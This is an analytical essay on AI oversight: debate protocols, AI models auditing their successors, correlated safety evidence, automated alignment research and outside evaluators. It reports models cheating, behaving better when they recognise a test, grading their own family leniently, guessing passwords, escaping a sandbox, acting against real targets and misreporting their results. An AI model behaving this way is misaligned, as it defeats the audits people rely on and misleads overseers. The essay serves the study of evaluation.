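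Irving himself points out another problem with the choice of μ. Skilled debaters decide which questions reach the judge, and might steer towards strange ones that people rarely face. People could get all the strange questions wrong and still be right on more than 1 − ε of ordinary ones. Bob could then overturn every answer in the debate, which would leave no human judgement to rely on. Irving also considers measuring errors on the questions that trained debaters produce. Researchers can see these questions, but they would still have to assume people's error rate on them.

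The right value of ε is also hard to know, since measuring it requires known answers. One reply to Irving's post suggests having expert teams spend longer on some questions to get better answers. Another option is to raise ε until debates stop making progress, then lower it slightly. That would choose ε to keep the method useful, and the chosen value may be well below people's real error rate.

Finally, Bob's test would be far too large to write out. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and asking it about each question as it comes up. The researchers would reset Cliff every time to keep its answers consistent, and check a sample of questions to make sure it doesn't mark too many. But Cliff would have to work out much of its strategy before the debate began, and Irving is unsure how to avoid this.

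### What debate can add to a dependent evaluator

Debate is most useful when an evaluator has overlooked a flaw that it would recognise if someone pointed it out. A critic with different knowledge should be more likely to point out such a flaw. Narrowing the disagreement also helps, because an anchor may then be able to settle it. For example, a simple simulation of 1,000 pipes would show the judge how many false alarms to expect, whatever its intuition about detectors.

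If nobody in the debate thinks about how rare leaks are, though, more rounds are unlikely to help. A hundred debates between the same models might all approve the leak argument, and *automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that debate has no good way of combining such correlated evidence.

A critic's failure to find a flaw is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the critic has reliably found similar flaws before. People can measure this by running debates about arguments with known flaws and recording separately whether the critic raised each flaw and whether the judge accepted it. Suppose a judge misses 30% of flaws on its own. A critic finds 90% of those missed flaws, but the judge accepts only 30% of the critic's findings. Debate then lowers the miss rate to about 22%. A critic that found every flaw would lower it only to 21%, while a judge that accepted 60% of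 the original critic's findings would lower it to about 14%.

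## Can AI models certify their successors?

In early 2026, Anthropic's staff used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing that same model. The model's system card, the developer's report on its tests, identifies this as a risk because a model could have interfered with its own measurements to conceal problems. For Opus 4.8, Claude models scored about 2,600 audit sessions, and Opus 4.7 summarised transcripts from Opus 4.8's training.

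The audits had grown by September, when Anthropic put Claude Mythos 5.1 through about 4,100 sessions. In each one, an investigator model placed the new model in a simulated situation, such as a user's attempt at fraud. The investigator could play the users, make up tool results, and rewind the conversation to try something else. A judge model then scored the transcript for several dozen kinds of behaviour, including deception and recklessness. The investigators were Mythos 5 and a version of it without safeguards, and Mythos 5 was also the judge.

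People could not read everything themselves, because the assessment produced tens of thousands of transcripts. Experts reviewed hundreds of them. Anthropic takes some precautions. People wrote most of the roughly 2,100 scenarios, and the tests avoid the tools and prompts used in training, since the new model may have learned to do well on those. Researchers also examine the model's activations, and outside organisations run their own tests.

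Anthropic treats the audit scores as useful mainly for comparing models. Comparison removes some of the effect of shared errors, because a judge that overlooks a fifth of the deception in both models can still rank them correctly. It doesn't help if the judge overlooks more in one model than in the other, as Fiedler's judge did. If a new model misbehaves as often as its predecessor but more subtly, the comparison will show an improvement.

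Anthropic also checks whether its models favour Claude models when grading. Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them, the first model since Opus 4.7 to do so. This didn't affect Mythos 5.1's own audit, because Mythos 5 judged it, but it would matter if Mythos 5.1 judged a later audit.

### What a predecessor can overlook

Some of the environments that trained Mythos 5.1 to use a computer opened with a login screen but gave no password, and training rewarded the model for guessing common ones such as "admin123". Staff noticed this while reading transcripts. Anthropic then tested its released models on other tasks with login screens, and every model looked for or guessed credentials every time.

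Anthropic then audited all its computer-use environments and found that about half rewarded hacks or left openings for them. It had tested for such faults before training, but with older, less capable models, which couldn't find some of the hacks. It also hadn't rechecked old environments after improving its methods. A predecessor can therefore miss a fault because it is less capable, even if it isn't biased towards its successor. Anthropic has since found that weaker models catch more of these hacks with better prompts and much more computing time.

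If every Claude model guesses passwords, a Claude judge may not flag the guessing as wrong. But a model may also flag behavior in a transcript that it would engage in itself, so the judge's behavior needs testing.

Mythos 5 had already shown serious problems when it judged the audit. In June, Anthropic had assessed its behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. In August, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on a test in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

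Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this and other incidents partly to motivated reasoning, in which a model argues its way to a conclusion that suits its purpose. Anthropic added a measure of motivated reasoning to its audit. Mythos 5 therefore had to check its successor for a fault that Anthropic had just diagnosed in Mythos 5.

AISI had also found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, according to an analysis by Simula, a Norwegian research institute. The rate may still be low if older versions rarely did this, and the finding is about how the model behaves during a task, which is different from how well it judges a transcript.

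### Asking a model whether the report is fair

Anthropic also has models review what it writes about safety. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a review by Mythos 5 of the section on misalignment, the danger that a model's aims differ from those its developers intended. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Mythos 5 had access to internal messages, documents and code, and completed the review in 24 minutes. The review began by disclosing Mythos 5's conflict of interest, then described the section as candid and largely faithful.

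Mythos 5 also made three criticisms, which Anthropic published and accepted as fair. First, one part of the report was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Second, a mechanism for excluding certain data had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Third, Anthropic had removed from the public version an incident that Mythos 5 considered especially informative.

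Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to review a draft of the Mythos 5.1 system card without reading earlier reviews, so that they wouldn't influence its judgement. Mythos 5 found the draft accurate but objected to some omissions, including two observations by outside partners and some known gaps in the audit. Anthropic replied that it needed other parties' approval to describe the observations, and that some behaviours are too rare to measure well in any feasible number of sessions.

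These reviews could go against Anthropic, and partly did, so they are not no-lose investigations of the kind Titelbaum describes. But because the reviewer compares a draft with the company's internal record, it is much more likely to detect something that Anthropic knew and left out than something that nobody there had thought of.

Anthropic's February risk report had a gap of this second sort. It had not considered the company's human feedback platforms as a source of risk. Filters against help with biological weapons had been off for contractors on those platforms since May 2025, and about 50,000 people had access. After discovering the gap, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low.

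### How errors could pass from model to model

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl and colleagues at AISI imagine this practice leading to a chain of AI agents, each more capable than the last. People and Agent 0 gather evidence about whether Agent 1 is scheming, or covertly pursuing a goal of its own. If the estimated risk is low enough, developers deploy Agent 1, which then helps assess Agent 2, and so on. Supporters of the plan hope that each increase in capability will be small enough for the older agent to assess the newer one.

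Bowkis and colleagues argue that even agents with no intent to deceive could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong. They set aside the case of a scheming Agent 0, which could sabotage the whole chain.

Developers can't directly measure whether a powerful model is safe, because they would have to put it where it could do serious harm. Instead, they study indirect evidence, such as its answers on honesty tests, and judge what the results imply. Experts can misjudge indirect evidence for a long time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, an idea that physicists gave up after experiments and special relativity undermined it. They could correct the mistake because they kept testing their theories, but developers might discover a mistaken safety assessment only after the model has caused a catastrophe.

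Human researchers make mistakes of this kind too. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect agents' mistakes to be harder to find:

- Training on people's approval favours errors that reviewers miss.
- Agents may make mistakes that no human researcher would make, so reviewers don't look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under study that it is being tested.
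- Agents can produce more research than people have time to check, and may eventually rely on concepts that people can't follow.
- Agents with the same training may repeat one another's mistakes.

The danger increases if agents also design the measures of safety, because a flaw in one measure would affect all the research that uses it as a target.

This argument is a forecast, and the paper accepts that many errors by current models are fairly easy to catch. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. But the faults in Anthropic's computer-use environments fit the forecast quite well. Older models failed to find the hacks, which was enough to let the faulty environments through even without deception.

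### Ten favourable studies

Developers can also make mistakes when they combine studies that are each sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest a new agent isn't scheming but assume the same theory of why agents behave as they do. If that theory is false, all ten papers could be misleading.

Some made-up numbers show how much this can matter. Before any studies, a new model has a 10% chance of being unsafe. Each study is certain to be favourable if the model is safe, and 50% likely to be favourable if it is unsafe. All ten turn out favourable. If q is the probability of that result when the model is unsafe, Bayes' rule gives:

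P(unsafe | ten favourable studies) = 0.1 × q / (0.1 × q + 0.9)

If the studies are independent, q is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The remaining risk is then about 0.01%.

Suppose all ten studies rely on an assumption that has a 20% chance of being false. If it is false, every study will be favourable even if the model is unsafe. Overall, q is therefore 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.201, and the remaining risk is about 2.2%. That is roughly 200 times the risk calculated for independent studies, although the ten results are the same.

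| Favourable studies | Risk if the studies are independent | Risk with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 4.3% |
| 5 | 0.35% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 2.2% |
| 100 | practically zero | 2.2% |

After ten studies, almost all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the assumption is false, so another ninety studies of the same kind would barely reduce the risk. Research that lowered that chance from 20% to 2% would reduce the risk to about 0.2%.

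The risk also accumulates over successive generations. If each of ten generations has an independent 2.2% chance of being unsafe, the chance that at least one is unsafe is about 20%. The figure is lower if failures tend to occur together, but any unsafe model that gets through may then help to assess the next one.

#### Does a model behave the same way in a test?

Many safety tests rely on a model behaving in a test much as it does elsewhere. Anthropic's August risk report gives four reasons to think severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely: experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, the current models' training processes, and the alignment assessment. If models behave better when they recognise a test, the evidence from both earlier models and the current assessment could be too favourable. The report notes as a limitation that models may recognise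 tests more often than Anthropic believes.

The system card for Mythos 5.2, released in November, suggests that this problem is growing. As cheema explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), an investigator with tools for reading activations reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored the result. The score indicated that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

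A small experiment with Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of its attempts, but in only 7% when told at the start of the prompt that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same statement had little effect on Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it.

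These results are tentative, and peralice chose the change to the prompt that seemed most telling. But if an audit affected a model the way that line affected Fable 5.2, the audit would miss about four fifths of the cheating even if the judge scored every transcript correctly. A better judge, or one from another company, would not solve this.

Fable 5.2's explanations also misled peralice for a while. An automated grader had marked some of the model's attempts as cheating, but peralice suspected a bug in the grader because of what the model wrote. Closer inspection showed that Fable 5.2 had misstated the numbers in its own code. The grader was right, and a human reviewer who relied on the model's account would have overruled the grader.

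#### Who combines the evidence?

Someone has to turn the evidence into a rating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, argues that Anthropic's ratings ultimately depend on "vibes", though he thinks they usually lead to good decisions. On biological threats, he asks what kind of higher score would have changed the rating. Unless a developer says this in advance, readers can't easily tell whether the tests could have counted against the model.

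Writing down the assumptions behind each study would help. Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that show which pieces of evidence depend on which others. But some shared assumptions are unknown, and a new ability can create new dependence. For instance, several studies might rely on a model being unable to influence its own training. If a later model learns to influence its training, those studies could all fail at once.

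Asking an agent to pick the few most important studies would make the evidence easier to combine. But people would then rely on the agent's judgement of which studies matter, which may have the same flaws as the research.

### Starting with research that people can check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he suggests starting with research that experiments or formal methods can check. Developers could then use the results to improve how they evaluate the remaining research. For example, an AI agent might develop a better way to detect planted faults in a model, and people could test the method on models whose faults they know.

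Some judgement would remain. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even a seemingly simple safety experiment requires choices about which behaviours to look for, how to set up the test and how to interpret what the model does. Carlsmith's approach still lets developers find out how well the agents do part of the work before relying on them for more of it.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested this kind of research in August 2026. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to reduce in small, openly available models. The faults included deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours:

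1. An agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, then proposed a training method.
2. It wrote a short paper describing the method before seeing any results, and could not revise the paper afterwards.
3. Monitoring models checked that the code matched the paper and did not use test data or answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks.

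The agents never saw the test questions. Their score was the geometric mean, across benchmarks, of the share of the possible improvement they achieved. A method that achieved 90% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks but none on a third scored zero, while one that achieved 30% on each scored 30%. This made it hard to do well by exploiting a single benchmark. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

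For all ten faults, the best-scoring method also improved results on another benchmark the agents didn't know about. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, the trained models did better in almost every comparison.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also had up to eight hours to develop methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

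But people could not revise their proposals after seeing a score, while the agents tried about 150 methods and reported the best. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores makes a method look better than it is. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random error, the best score would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. The results on the hidden benchmark make it unlikely that luck explains the whole improvement, but the comparison with people is still unfair. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that agents could find promising methods for people to refine.

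The experiment also used language models to grade some of the benchmarks and the simulated conversations, and Opus 4.8 to check the code written by agents built on Opus 4.8. An extension to two larger models gives weaker evidence that the improvements were real, because the agents optimised directly for scores from simulated conversations.

Chen and colleagues present their experiment as safer than the research that worries Bowkis and colleagues, because a benchmark decides whether a method works. But the choice of benchmarks mattered a great deal, and the improvement did not generalise when agents optimised for only one. People had chosen and validated the benchmarks beforehand, and every fault was already well known. The experiment is good evidence that agents can reduce faults people know how to measure. It doesn't test whether agents can discover an unknown fault or judge whether a new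 model is safe overall.

### What outside evaluators can add

Outside evaluators have already found problems that Anthropic says its internal evaluations missed. AISI found that Mythos 5 had acted against real targets. Another partner found that, in one of thousands of trials, Fable 5.1 had read files outside its sandbox, the isolated environment it was supposed to work in. The partner then searched its records and found that Fable 5 had done the same earlier.

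That shows the value of different tests. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the other partner's sandbox had a weakness the model could exploit through a compiler. Outsiders don't necessarily run better tests overall, since they may never see the problems Anthropic catches first.

Outsiders can also find weaknesses in a developer's argument using the developer's own evidence. In May, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low. Anthropic had also shared unpublished material with METR. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim.

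But outsiders often depend heavily on what the developer tells them. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on earlier trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It also ran a few of its own tests during ten working days of access. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) again used a questionnaire and an interview alongside its own testing. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

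Limited access can prevent reviewers from checking the facts independently. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's August report. They could assess whether its conclusions followed from the evidence it described, but not whether it described the evidence completely. Anthropic could veto or redact their review, though it removed nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions. They expect different terms in future.

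With more access, METR separately estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports the estimate as about 1.9 times, possibly as much as 3, and cites it to dispute Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed a threshold for automated research. People can compare an outside estimate like this with the company's own judgement.

#### When outsiders use the same tools

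An outsider who repeats a developer's audit with the same models can catch misreporting, mistakes in running the tests and selective use of results. But if the models share a blind spot, the second audit will probably have it too. In the example of ten studies, an eleventh favourable study leaves the risk at about 2.2% if it relies on the same assumption, but halves it to 1.1% if it doesn't and is otherwise just as informative.

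An outside evaluator with its own tests can also depend on the developer's software to run the models as intended. The security company Gray Swan used Anthropic's interface to test several Claude models with and without written reasoning. It later discovered that the models had been reasoning in both sets of tests, because Anthropic had changed a default setting. The mistake had already affected results in earlier system cards.

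Anthropic has announced that independent evaluators will get more information than Jurkovic and colleagues had. How much this helps depends on what the evaluators check. They could confirm that a company ran every test it described, with the right model and settings, without learning how much misconduct the judge overlooked.

To find that out, evaluators would need the original transcripts and a sample in which people had established the misconduct by other means, such as computer logs. They would also need to test whether Mythos 5.1 behaves differently when it recognises an audit. Otherwise, they could use another company's model to read all 4,100 sessions and still have no evidence of how Mythos 5.1 behaves when it does not recognise an audit.
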